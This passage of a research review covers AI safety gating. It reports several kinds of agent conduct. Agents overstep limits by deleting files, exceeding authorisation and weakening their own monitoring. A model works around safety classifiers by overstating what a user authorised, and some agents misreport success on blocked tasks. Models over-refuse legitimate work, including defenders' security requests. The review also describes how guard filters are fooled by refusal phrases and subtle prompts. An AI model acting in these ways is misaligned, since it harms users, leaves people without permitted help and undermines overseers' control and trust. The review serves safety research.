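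Under neutral instructions, blocking cut the share of runs in which personal data reached the reply by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. What models do after a block may matter as much as whether they attempt the call. In preliminary observations, some stopped, some tried other tools, and a few reported success on tasks the software had blocked.

### The same request with and without tools

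Cartagena and Teixeira gave the models tools in every run, so their results don't show whether a model would have refused the same request in an ordinary chat. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested this with five open-weight models and 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with both tools and more pressure on the model.

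Their main measure resembles the conditional gap, but it starts from the requests a model refused in chat instead of those it understood:

$$\text{divergence} = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to a forbidden call with tools}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

Qwen3-14B refused 289 of the 384 requests in chat. When given tools, it made a forbidden call for 150 of those, a divergence of 52%. A model can't lower this figure simply by refusing more often in chat, because the measure excludes every request it answered there.

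The last column below follows from the published rates and covers the requests that each model did not refuse in chat:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Refused in chat | Forbidden calls, of requests refused in chat | Forbidden calls, of the other requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 7 | 67% | 10% | 14% |
| Mistral | 7 | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 63% | 13% | 24% |
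| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 76% | 23% | 48% |

Every model made forbidden calls less often on requests it had refused in chat than on other requests. Refusal therefore carries over to tool use to some extent, most clearly in Llama, where the rate of forbidden calls was roughly halved. But a high refusal rate in chat is a poor predictor of how a model behaves with tools. Qwen3 and Llama refused about equally often in chat, yet Qwen3's divergence was more than twice as high.

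Divergence showed no trend with model size. The two 7-billion-parameter models scored 10% and 29%, and the largest model scored 23%. This is weak evidence against a gap that widens as models grow, because each model comes from a different developer and differences in training could easily hide an effect of size.

The scoring improves on that of *Mind the GAP* in two ways. The rules check the contents of each call for problems such as a missing approval or an explicit request for protected data, and they flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs with tools. The models also received no results from their calls, so they couldn't have looked at the data and then changed their minds.

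The comparison still changes wording as well as access to tools, since the chat versions mention no tools and the other versions name particular ones. Karne's experiment showed how much wording alone can affect whether a model recognises harm, and Gupta and colleagues accept that they can't attribute the whole difference to tools. Pressure raised divergence in only two of the five models, to 66% in Qwen3 and 35% in Mistral.

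Command R's low figure is partly due to how rarely it used tools. It called a tool for 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were forbidden. But it also called a tool for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. A model that seldom acts will seem safe when measured by the number of forbidden actions it takes, as will a model too weak to understand the request.

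### A refusal signal that weakens when tools are available

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They computed a refusal score for each request using averages of internal activity, as in earlier work on refusal directions. In four of the five models, the score was lower on average when the model had tools. Llama showed no significant change.

A low reading predicted forbidden calls in all five models. When a random run with a forbidden call was compared with a random run without one, the run with the forbidden call had the lower reading 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% expected by chance.

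To test whether the weaker signal causes the calls, the researchers reset the reading in each tool run to its value in the matching chat. About 150 of Qwen3's 300 runs had contained a forbidden call. The reset made about 36 of these safe, with the model making no call in about 22 and an acceptable call in about 14. The reset removed 13% of the forbidden calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 34% in Command R and 90% in Gemma, again mostly by stopping the model from making any call. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were forbidden.

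The signal therefore affects whether a model acts much more than how carefully it acts. In Mistral and Llama, strengthening it enough to prevent nearly all forbidden calls also prevented 87% to 90% of calls on harmless requests. A smaller increase in Mistral cut forbidden calls from 27% to 17% of runs and left harmless tool use unchanged, so the signal has some practical value.

It is less certain that the signal represents refusal. If it does, removing it should make a model refuse less. This happened in three models, but Qwen3 and Gemma refused harmful chat requests more often. The remaining forbidden calls may depend on parts of the refusal mechanism that a single direction misses, or on something else.

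### When training on written refusals changes tool calls

Developers mostly teach refusal through text. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models choose their words and tool calls through partly separate processes. If these processes were fully separate, training a model to refuse in words would not affect its tool calls. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy tested this in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) with seven open-weight models of 3 to 12 billion parameters.

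Each model had one tool, which fetched a web page. The researchers paired 296 harmful requests with relevant pages and gave the model each page's address. The models called the tool for between 8% (Mistral-7B) and 90% (Mistral-Nemo) of the harmful requests, compared with 95% to 100% of requests to summarize the same pages. The purpose of a request clearly affected whether the models called the tool, but not enough in most of them.

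About a third of the harmful calls (33.6%) came with a written refusal in the same turn. Models looking at a page first and declining afterwards can't explain all the mismatches in this experiment. Mistral-Nemo wrote a refusal with 47% of its harmful calls, and 87% of its harmful calls ended in a harmful answer. If both figures cover the same calls, then in at least 33% of them Mistral-Nemo refused, fetched the page and gave a harmful answer anyway.

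Mistral-7B showed the opposite mismatch. It rarely fetched the page but gave harmful answers from memory to 60% of all requests. An evaluator who checked only tool calls would have ranked it the safest of the seven models, although only two others gave harmful answers more often overall.

Nawal and colleagues then trained each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of the training examples involved tools. On new harmful requests, tool calls fell by 62 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo, 55 in Hermes-3 and 20 in Llama-3.1-8B. These three models still called the tool for at least 95% of harmless requests.

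The other four models gave less useful results. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls, but its harmless calls also fell, to 81%. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5 produced garbled calls. The researchers trained each model only once with one recipe, so a gentler recipe might have worked better. The three successes show that written refusal and tool calls are not completely separate in those models, but a developer can't count on the transfer.

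These results cover only reading a web page, which changes nothing. The researchers did not test tools that send messages or delete files, and such tools can do damage before the model writes its answer.

### Inferred permission

The experiments described so far used requests that a model should refuse. But many harmful agent actions start from a reasonable request, as Ana's did. The agent guesses what the user would want and treats that guess as permission to do it.

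Agents have to fill in some missing details, but *MobileGrail* (2026), which covers safety checks for agents that operate phones, distinguishes this from adding a new action. If a user asks for a calendar entry for a trip, the agent may take the address from the booking confirmation. If the confirmation also contains an instruction to forward the itinerary to an outside address, following it would disclose information without the user's permission. Even an instruction to do whatever Ella says does not authorise the agent to transfer money to her account.

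Even an agent's good reading of what a user wants is still a guess. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) contrasts this with a budget limit. A system can check afterwards whether a purchase went over budget, but it has no comparable way to confirm that the purchase was what the user wanted. User feedback helps, though people often judge a decision by its outcome.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes that what a system infers from a request may narrow an agent's existing permissions but never widen them. The assistant's guess that Ana wants Tuesday's clashes gone could limit it to Tuesday's meetings, but could not give it the right to delete meetings from Ben's calendar.

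Programming agents often overstep when nobody spells out the limits. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 harmless tasks in which an agent could overstep. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files and an old backup with the only copy of some passwords still in use. Three of the four products they tested deleted the backup.

In the paired tasks, Claude Code never overstepped when the request stated what it was allowed to touch. When the researchers removed only that statement, it overstepped in 17.1% of the tasks. Shen's model, which learned to respect limits it could read, had a similar advantage. An evaluation that states the limits therefore tests whether an agent obeys them, but provides little evidence of whether it can infer them.

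How often a model overstepped depended even more on the software around it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another. Across all models, the rate was at most 4.5% in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing, and between 5.4% and 27.7% in the three more permissive products.

### Deciding whose instruction counts

Permission can be unclear even when someone gives an explicit instruction. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models in 1,072 simulated work scenarios, in which a simulated user pressured the agent over several messages. In one scenario, Gemini 2.5 Flash's role allowed it to suggest old files for deletion but not to delete any without explicit confirmation. The user first asked for a list, then told it to remove the largest batch and skip the individual confirmations. Gemini deleted the files on the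 grounds that the user had authorised it.

An automated judge rated this unsafe because the user had never confirmed the specific files. Gemini's reading is understandable, though, since the user had told it to delete them. The verdict depends on whether the rules of the role outrank the user's later instruction. People can disagree about such cases. Pairs of annotators who reviewed 160 runs from the study agreed in 80% of them on whether the agent had behaved safely.

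Older models were poor at ranking instructions even when nothing was at stake. Developers usually give standing instructions in a system message, which is supposed to take priority over the user's messages. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) created direct conflicts between the two, such as a system message that required at least ten sentences and a user message that asked for fewer than five. They combined 100 writing tasks with six kinds of conflict and used each conflict in both directions, which made 1,200 prompts.

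The six models' average rates of obeying the system message ranged from 9.6% (Qwen-7B) to 45.8% (GPT-4o mini). They complied 75% to 91% of the time when they had only one instruction to follow, so they were able to do what the system message asked. Larger models did little or no better. Llama's average rose only from 10% with 8 billion parameters to 16% with 70 billion, and GPT-4o did slightly worse than GPT-4o mini.

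Social cues influenced the models more than the official ranking of instructions did. In another test, the researchers attributed one instruction to a chief executive and the other to an intern, or one to a majority of experts and the other to a minority. Among replies that satisfied exactly one instruction, GPT-4o mini followed the expert majority 78% of the time but the system message only 48%. For Qwen-7B, the figures were 66% and 14%. An agent with the same tendency might give more weight to an impressive job title than to rules set by the people entitled to instruct it.

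These results come from GPT-4o-era models given conflicting formatting instructions. Geng and colleagues deliberately left out safety rules and agents. Newer models may rank instructions better, and a model may take a safety rule more seriously than a rule about sentence count. The experiment shows that a model can follow instructions well and still fail to prioritize the right source when instructions conflict.

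### Missing harm recognition and missing permission

An agent can recognise harm but miss a lack of permission, or the other way round. Four actions illustrate the difference:

| | With permission | Without permission |
|---|---|---|
| **Little or no damage** | Archiving old promotions at the user's request | Archiving them when the user asked only for suggestions |
| **Serious harm** | Sending an abusive message that the user dictated | Deleting the only copy of live passwords while tidying a folder |

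It takes a permission check to catch the unrequested archiving and a harm check to catch the abusive message, which *MobileGrail* treats as unsafe even if the user specifies its wording and recipient.

Zhang and colleagues compared how often agents exceeded their authorisation in matched tasks where the unauthorised action would or would not cause direct harm, such as a privacy breach. Agents took the action in 17.9% of runs when it was harmful and 20.8% when it was not. The small difference suggests that recognising harm is not what usually keeps agents within their authority, so most of these failures would probably remain even if agents became better at spotting harm.

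The causes that Jia and colleagues identified also point to permission as a separate problem. They analysed 170 unsafe runs and assigned each a main cause:

| Main cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| Poor reasoning about authority | 48 |
| Giving in to pressure | 40 |
| Misreading the context | 29 |
| Failing to think through consequences | 26 |
| Other | 27 |

In 79 of the runs, the agent crossed a limit on its authority or skipped a required confirmation. Poor reasoning about authority was the cause almost twice as often as failure to consider consequences. Because the researchers built the scenarios around particular kinds of failure, these proportions don't show how often each cause occurs in ordinary work.

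An agent can recognise a problem and still act without checking whether it has permission. In *Mind the GAP*, a keyword search found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning acknowledged the risk in 222 of 254 runs with forbidden tool calls. In one example, it noticed that the user was trying to manipulate it and decided not to help bypass security. It then tried to read four live credentials, reasoning that the tools' access controls would determine whether the user had permission. The software blocked the calls, but in most of the study's runs nothing would have stopped them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers two real cases in which OpenAI's agents considered whether to preserve safety monitoring but took routine instructions as permission to weaken it, for reasons the company cannot yet fully explain.

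When an agent lacks permission, asking the user addresses the problem more directly than recognising harm better does. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, agents that consulted the user before finishing a task exceeded their authorisation in 14.0% of runs, against 21.6% for agents that did not. Asking may not have caused the whole difference, since more cautious agents are also more likely to ask. The simulated user answered reliably and rejected every unauthorised proposal, whereas real users of Claude Code approve nearly everything.

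## Whether reasoning and separate filters narrow the gap

Human approval is a weak safeguard when people approve nearly everything, so much of the checking has to be automatic. To make automatic checks draw on what a model understands, developers mainly either train the model to reason about a written policy before it answers or add a separate filter that reads requests and answers.

### Training a model to reason from a policy

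OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method of the first kind, which the company used for its early reasoning models, such as o1. OpenAI blamed harmful answers and over-refusal partly on two features of earlier training. Models had to answer at once, without time to think about borderline requests. They also had to infer the safety rules from labelled examples, much as Slutzky's student model had to infer its teacher's seven rules. The new method has four steps:

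1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. A reasoning model receives safety-related requests together with the text of the relevant policy. It writes a chain of thought that applies the policy, then an answer. Another model that can read the policy filters out poor examples.
3. OpenAI deletes the policy text and trains the model from step 1 on the requests, reasoning and answers that remain.
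4. In reinforcement learning, a reward model that can read the policy scores the trained model's answers to further requests.

The model learns the policy because step 3 deletes it from the training examples. Suppose a policy requires office assistants to get the owner's consent before changing a calendar. Ana asks a model that can see this rule to change Ben's calendar. The model reasons that the calendar is Ben's and writes to him for consent. The training example keeps Ana's request, the reasoning and the message to Ben, but leaves out the rule. To reproduce the reasoning, the model being trained has to learn the rule and when it applies.

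In principle, reasoning before answering reduces mismatched generalisation. A model that works out the plain meaning of an unusual request can compare that meaning with the policy, so it doesn't need a safety training example in the same form. OpenAI published a chain of thought in which o1 did this and then refused.

On OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted manipulation better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and it also refused fewer harmless requests. Greater caution alone would not have improved both results, so o1's gating was probably more accurate. But o1 differed from the other models in much more than its safety training, so the comparison can't show how much the policy contributed.

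*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) examines attempts to pass this kind of reasoning from stronger models to weaker ones. When the stronger models were given the policy text, the larger ones gave safer responses, so more capable models seem better at applying a stated rule. The weaker models, however, must respond without the text, and the paper attributes unsafe behaviour to the underlying base model.

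### Reasoning that notes the risk and helps anyway

A model that can reason still needs suitable training to be safe. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025) tested four open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Three had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and they gave harmful answers to between 36% and 60% of 50 openly harmful questions. The fourth, Qwen3-14B, gave harmful answers to only 4%, but this rose to 84% and 92% under two kinds of manipulation. The open-weight reasoning models in DESPITE were also unreliable at avoiding danger.

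The researchers then trained the models on 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests, complete with the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written, and 100 responses to harmless ones. An automated filter had approved all of the safe responses. Harmful answers fell only from 59% to 41% on average. When the researchers read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, they found five faults:

- *Lack of safety awareness*: the reasoning never registers the harm.
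- *Strong vacillation*: it registers the harm but considers helping anyway.
- *Weak vacillation*: it rejects the harmful core of the request but hesitates over parts that look innocent, such as a role the user wants the model to play.
- *Harmful additions*: it spells out harmful details while discussing the risk.
- *Inconsistency*: the answer contradicts the reasoning, for example by helping after the model has concluded that it should refuse.

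Only the first is clearly a failure to recognize harm. In the vacillation and harmful-addition cases, the model identifies the harm and the failure comes later. The same is usually true when an answer contradicts a decision to refuse.

Weak vacillation did the most damage, although the responses containing it were themselves safe. The filter let them through, so their share of the training examples rose from 33% to 66%. Removing examples with any of the other faults did not make the 7-billion-parameter model safer, but also removing those with weak vacillation cut its harmful answers from 45% to 21%. The model had apparently learned from the hesitation that it could partly comply with harmful requests.

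Zhang and colleagues also tried other training examples. The averages below cover all four models, with harmful answers averaged over plain and manipulated requests:

| Safety examples used in training | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1's ordinary reasoning | 40.8% | 1.9% |
| The same, with an instruction to look for risks | 11.5% | 5.5% |
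| The same, with further instructions against hesitation and inconsistency | 5.7% | 7.5% |
| Short reasoning written by GPT-4o | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| A GPT-4o checklist of eight kinds of harm | 4.2% | 9.4% |
| A stock refusal with no reasoning | 31.5% | 4.8% |

Short reasoning and a simple checklist worked about as well as long reasoning. The benefit seems to come from recognizing the harm and deciding to refuse, which took little thought for these requests. Requests like Ana's, where the answer depends on who owns what, may need more thought.

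Training on refusals without reasoning gave erratic results. It reduced Qwen3-14B's harmful answers to 1%, but also lowered its score on a programming test from 64% to 26%. It did not make the 7-billion-parameter model any safer. All the successful methods also increased over-refusal, so some of their benefit came from greater caution.

### Why a weaker filter inherits the gap

A guard model is usually much smaller than the model it protects, because it has to check many messages at low cost. The main model may therefore understand requests that the guard cannot. Suppose the main model would comply with 40 harmful requests, and its guard understands 30 of them and flags 27, so 13 get through. Even if the guard flagged every request it understands, it would stop only three more, and the other ten would still get through. If a new main model also complies with 20 more harmful requests that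 the guard can't understand, the original 13 become 33. The gap for the whole system has then widened, although the guard is as good as before.

A guard could flag everything it doesn't understand, but this would increase over-refusal. It could also check the main model's answer, which is often plainer than the request. But retraining Karne's guard showed that poor understanding is only one reason guards fail.

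### Ten guards on public and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten public guards on 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful aim as ordinary business or research. Qwen3Guard was the most accurate guard on the published prompts, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on those to 33.8% on the new ones. The other guards also did worse on the new prompts.

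These accuracy figures exaggerate the drop for some guards. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only ten of the new ones, and a guard that rarely flags anything scores well on harmless prompts. Young's published totals allow a rough estimate of how many harmful prompts each guard caught:

| Guard (parameters in billions) | Accuracy, public → new | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught | Errors on harmless prompts |
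|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8) | 91.0% → 33.8% | 91% | 30% | 9% |
| WildGuard (7) | 87.1% → 41.5% | 85% | 38% | 8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8) | 84.8% → 46.9% | 83% | 44% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma (2) | 66.2% → 27.6% | 49% | 23% | 6% |
| ShieldGemma (9) | 57.5% → 29.7% | 33% | 25% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1) | 60.9% → 51.0% | 59% | 50% | 36% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8) | 51.1% → 24.8% | 22% | 19% | 3% |

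The estimates assume that each guard did as well on the ten harmless new prompts as on other harmless prompts. If a guard got all ten wrong, its catch rate on the harmful new prompts would be up to seven points higher.

The drop is large either way for the three most accurate guards, but it nearly disappears for the larger Llama Guard because that guard missed about four fifths of the harmful prompts in both groups.

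Young suggests that some guards may have been trained on the public prompts or overfitted to their style. But the new prompts were also subtler, and Young acknowledges that they may be biased towards styles expected to fool the guards. At least one published example is a question that an honest trainee in computer security might ask. Karne's experiment is better evidence that guards depend on blunt language.

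In two families, the larger guard was less accurate overall than the smaller one. The smaller Llama Guard caught more harmful prompts partly because it flagged more prompts overall, including over a third of the harmless ones. The two ShieldGemma models made similar numbers of errors on harmless prompts, so comparing them is fairer. But changing only the smaller model's instruction template moved its accuracy between 49% and 69%, a much wider range than the eight-point difference between the two sizes. These results are weak evidence that size harms a guard, but they show that a larger guard isn't reliably better.

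Nemotron Safety Guard wrote a substantive reply instead of a verdict in 14% of its responses, and an older version of Granite Guardian did so in 11%. Some of those replies contained the harmful help the filters were supposed to block.

### Guards that mistake a refusal for safety

A guard that reads answers has to recognise harmful help even when the answer also contains a refusal. But developers often collect safe responses for its training data by giving harmful requests to a model that refuses them. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labelled "unharmful". A guard trained on such data can learn to treat refusal phrases as a sign of safety.

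To test for this, the researchers added refusal phrases to harmful responses. At least one of three phrases changed WildGuard's verdict to "unharmful" for 38% of the responses, more than half of those it had originally caught. Unrelated sentences changed the verdict for under 1%. Two other guards had been trained on more varied safe responses, such as explanations of the harm and offers of other help. The refusal phrases changed their verdicts for only about 5% of the responses, close to their rates for unrelated sentences.

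Smaller guards generally made this error more often. In the three families with two sizes, the smaller guard's error rate was 6 to 7 percentage points higher on average. Greater capability therefore seems to reduce this error, unlike in Young's comparison.

The error matters even if nobody is trying to fool the guard, because models sometimes mix refusal phrases with harmful help without being told to, as the largest Gemma 3 model did. It may also have affected the reasoning study by Zhang and colleagues, who judged answers with Llama Guard 3, one of the guards that refusal phrases can mislead. One of their training sets taught models to begin refusals with "Sorry". If a model apologised and then helped with a harmful request, Llama Guard 3 might have counted the answer as safe.

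Feng and colleagues largely corrected the problem without retraining by suppressing a small set of internal components associated with it. In seven guards, this cut the average rate of changed verdicts from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little effect on the guards' ability to detect harm or recognise genuine refusals.

### What an efficient filter cannot guarantee

Better training data can fix particular errors, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some filters cannot catch every harmful request. Their main theorem covers filters that read requests, run much faster than the model they protect, have no access to its internals and must let ordinary requests through. Under a cryptographic assumption, there is a model for which no such filter can distinguish certain harmful requests from innocent ones.

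The assumption is that there are time-lock puzzles, which someone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. In this extreme case of the weak-guard problem, the model has enough compute to solve the puzzle and the filter doesn't, so the model understands something the filter can't read.

Another theorem covers filters that read the model's answers. It holds even for a filter that runs longer than the model, but only where it is extremely difficult to judge whether an answer is harmful. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that would quietly exclude certain groups of customers.

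A worst-case theorem of this kind proves that at least one model has the problem, not that Claude or GPT does. Ball and colleagues accept that their constructed model may behave in contrived ways, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography that once looked artificial have led to real attacks, including a theft of over $60 million in 2016 from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. The theorem also gives no failure rate. A filter could stop 99.9% of the harmful requests that people actually send and still be unable to catch every possible one.

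Developers can also relax the theorem's conditions, but this usually has drawbacks. A filter as powerful as the model would take about as much compute to run, and someone would have to make sure it was safe. A filter that blocked everything remotely suspicious would block many innocent requests. The theorem doesn't cover filters that read the model's internal activity, but that doesn't guarantee they will catch everything.

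Two further theorems apply to any efficient filter of requests, regardless of how it compares with the model, but they assume that the model cooperates with a malicious user. No reported behaviour of current models matches that assumption, though models do occasionally act against their own filters. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

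### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has built filters that read the model's internal activity, but its first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), instead used one guard model to check requests and another to check answers. Both were trained on examples generated from a written set of rules, the "constitution". According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these guards cut the success rate of attempts to get past the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing use by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

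The first version judged requests and answers separately, so it could miss harm that was apparent only from reading them together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement with two stages. As the main model writes its answer, a probe computes a running score from a weighted sum of the model's activations. If the score passes a threshold, a guard model based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the request and answer together and produces its own score. The system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weight.

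The probe adds almost no computation because the main model has already computed the activations. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 20,000 times less computation per token than a separate 4-billion-parameter guard. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent only about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage.

This design partly avoids the problem of a guard that understands less than the main model, because the probe uses the main model's own processing. On about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain harmful answers, a probe alone performed almost as well as the Haiku-based guard. Combining the probe with that guard worked better than combining two separate guards, whose outputs were more alike.

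These results are more encouraging than those of Mishra and colleagues, whose internal detectors did no better than the models' own refusals. Cunningham and colleagues' probe read every layer and followed the answer as the model wrote it, while Mishra and colleagues' detectors read only two points in the text. The probe also had a narrower scope, covering only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

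The researchers compared four successive designs:

| Design | Computation, relative to the first | Serious failures per million attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for requests and answers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One guard reading both together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A small guard, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a guard combined with the probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

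A serious failure is a method that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers spent roughly 1,700 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on the final design. They found one such method, and none that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the main testing programme had found methods that worked on all eight against the third design, using automated tools and substantial effort.

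The final system clearly uses less computation than the first design, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% when guarding Claude Opus 4. The gain in robustness is less certain. At the first design's failure rate, testers would have expected about four serious failures in 198,000 attempts, but they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The designs also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards for testers along the way.

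The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports that the final design refused 0.05% of traffic, 87% less than the original system's 0.38%. But the researchers' own version of the older design refused 0.073%, and compared with that the drop is about a third. Even a 0.05% rate could burden some users, because most conversations have nothing to do with weapons and the refusals may be concentrated in the few that touch on related subjects. If 1% of requests concerned biology or chemistry and all the refusals fell among them, the filter would refuse 5% of those requests.

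Anthropic accepted far more refusals for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, with stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", meaning that the company deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless. Blocked requests go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the filters held back most of the extra capability. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 scored far higher.

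The margin was widest in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because the model could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon. However, Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that in more than 95% of sessions, no filter triggered a switch to the weaker model.

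Anthropic has since narrowed the margin in biology. In August it rewrote the biology filter's constitution and retrained the filter, which cut switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still switched. Progress in cybersecurity was less steady. In June, a retrained filter blocked a newly reported bypass in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless programming requests. By September, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic checked that the new biology filter still generally caught harmful requests, but its announcement does not give the share that the filter misses.

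## Telling better gating from more refusals

A filter that blocks almost every biology question will also block almost every dangerous one, so a high catch rate alone doesn't show that the filter can distinguish dangerous questions from legitimate ones. Likewise, a model that refuses everything has a conditional gap of zero but is useless. Evaluators therefore have to judge gating on both harmful and legitimate requests.

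### Two models with the same catch rate

Suppose two models each refuse 95% of harmful requests, but Model A refuses 2% of legitimate requests and Model B refuses 30%. If they each receive 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, the results are:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 95 | 95 |
| Harmful requests answered | 5 | 5 |
| Legitimate requests refused | 198 | 2,970 |
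| Share of refusals that were correct | 32% | 3% |

A test made up only of harmful requests would rate them equal. One measure that separates them is Youden's *J*:

$$J = \text{share of harmful requests refused} - \text{share of legitimate requests refused}$$

Model A scores 0.93 and Model B 0.65. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and so does one that refuses nothing.

*J* gives both error rates equal weight, which may not suit the harm in question. A model that refused 99% of harmful requests and 30% of legitimate ones would score 0.69, well below Model A's score. It would refuse four more harmful requests than Model A and 2,772 more legitimate ones. That many extra wrongful refusals are not justified if the harm is spam, but a developer might accept them if it is biological weapons.

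*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) found a similar change in Claude. It uses 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set repeats the same task with three targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 both refused every request in the riskiest group. Opus 4.5 refused 33% of the harmless requests and Opus 4.7 refused 77%, so *J* fell from 0.67 to 0.23. Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's models cited safety policy in stock wording, so the change may come from a filter around the model.

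The score also depends on which requests count as harmful. Even the requests in the riskiest group had a legitimate research purpose, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 17% of them, which gave it a *J* of 0.13. But it refused 96% of a separate set of 15 requests that openly aimed at harm. If those were the harmful group, its *J* would be 0.92.

### Tests for over-refusal

The two best-known tests of over-refusal, XSTest and OR-Bench, use harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a frozen computer program. According to Weidener and colleagues, XSTest has 250 handwritten prompts of this kind. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), another model labels each reply to these tests as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and both kinds of refusal count towards the over-refusal rate.

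Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six models on both tests in August 2026, using the harder part of OR-Bench, and on several sets of harmful requests. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models agreed:

| Model | XSTest (harmless) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, refusals by the model | 0.4% | 6.2% | 80.8% |
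| Claude Opus 5, including filter blocks | 1.6% | 23.6% | 97.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 94.9% |

These models now do too well on XSTest for it to distinguish them, but OR-Bench-Hard still does. Much like the two made-up models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash refuse harmful requests at similar rates but harmless ones at very different rates.

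Opus 5's results depend on whether the evaluator counts the filter that Anthropic runs in front of it. On OR-Bench-Hard, the filter caused about three quarters of the refusals. Users see a refusal whether it comes from the filter or the model, but a developer who wants fewer refusals needs to know which one to change.

Agents can be too cautious as well. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether agents correctly choose between proceeding with an action and holding back. Models held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, and proceeded in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. The two groups of cases are nearly equal in size, so the mix of scenarios doesn't explain the imbalance. A gate that always held back would be 47.2% accurate, and one that never did would be 52.8% accurate, so an overall accuracy near 50% could result from either too much caution or too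 little.

### When defenders sound like attackers

People who defend computer systems have to discuss attacks, so their requests can look much like an attacker's. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 real requests from defenders in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an authorised event in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

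The models refused 30.5% of requests containing security words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. They most often refused requests to make systems more secure (43.8%) and to analyse malware (34.3%), two of a defender's main jobs.

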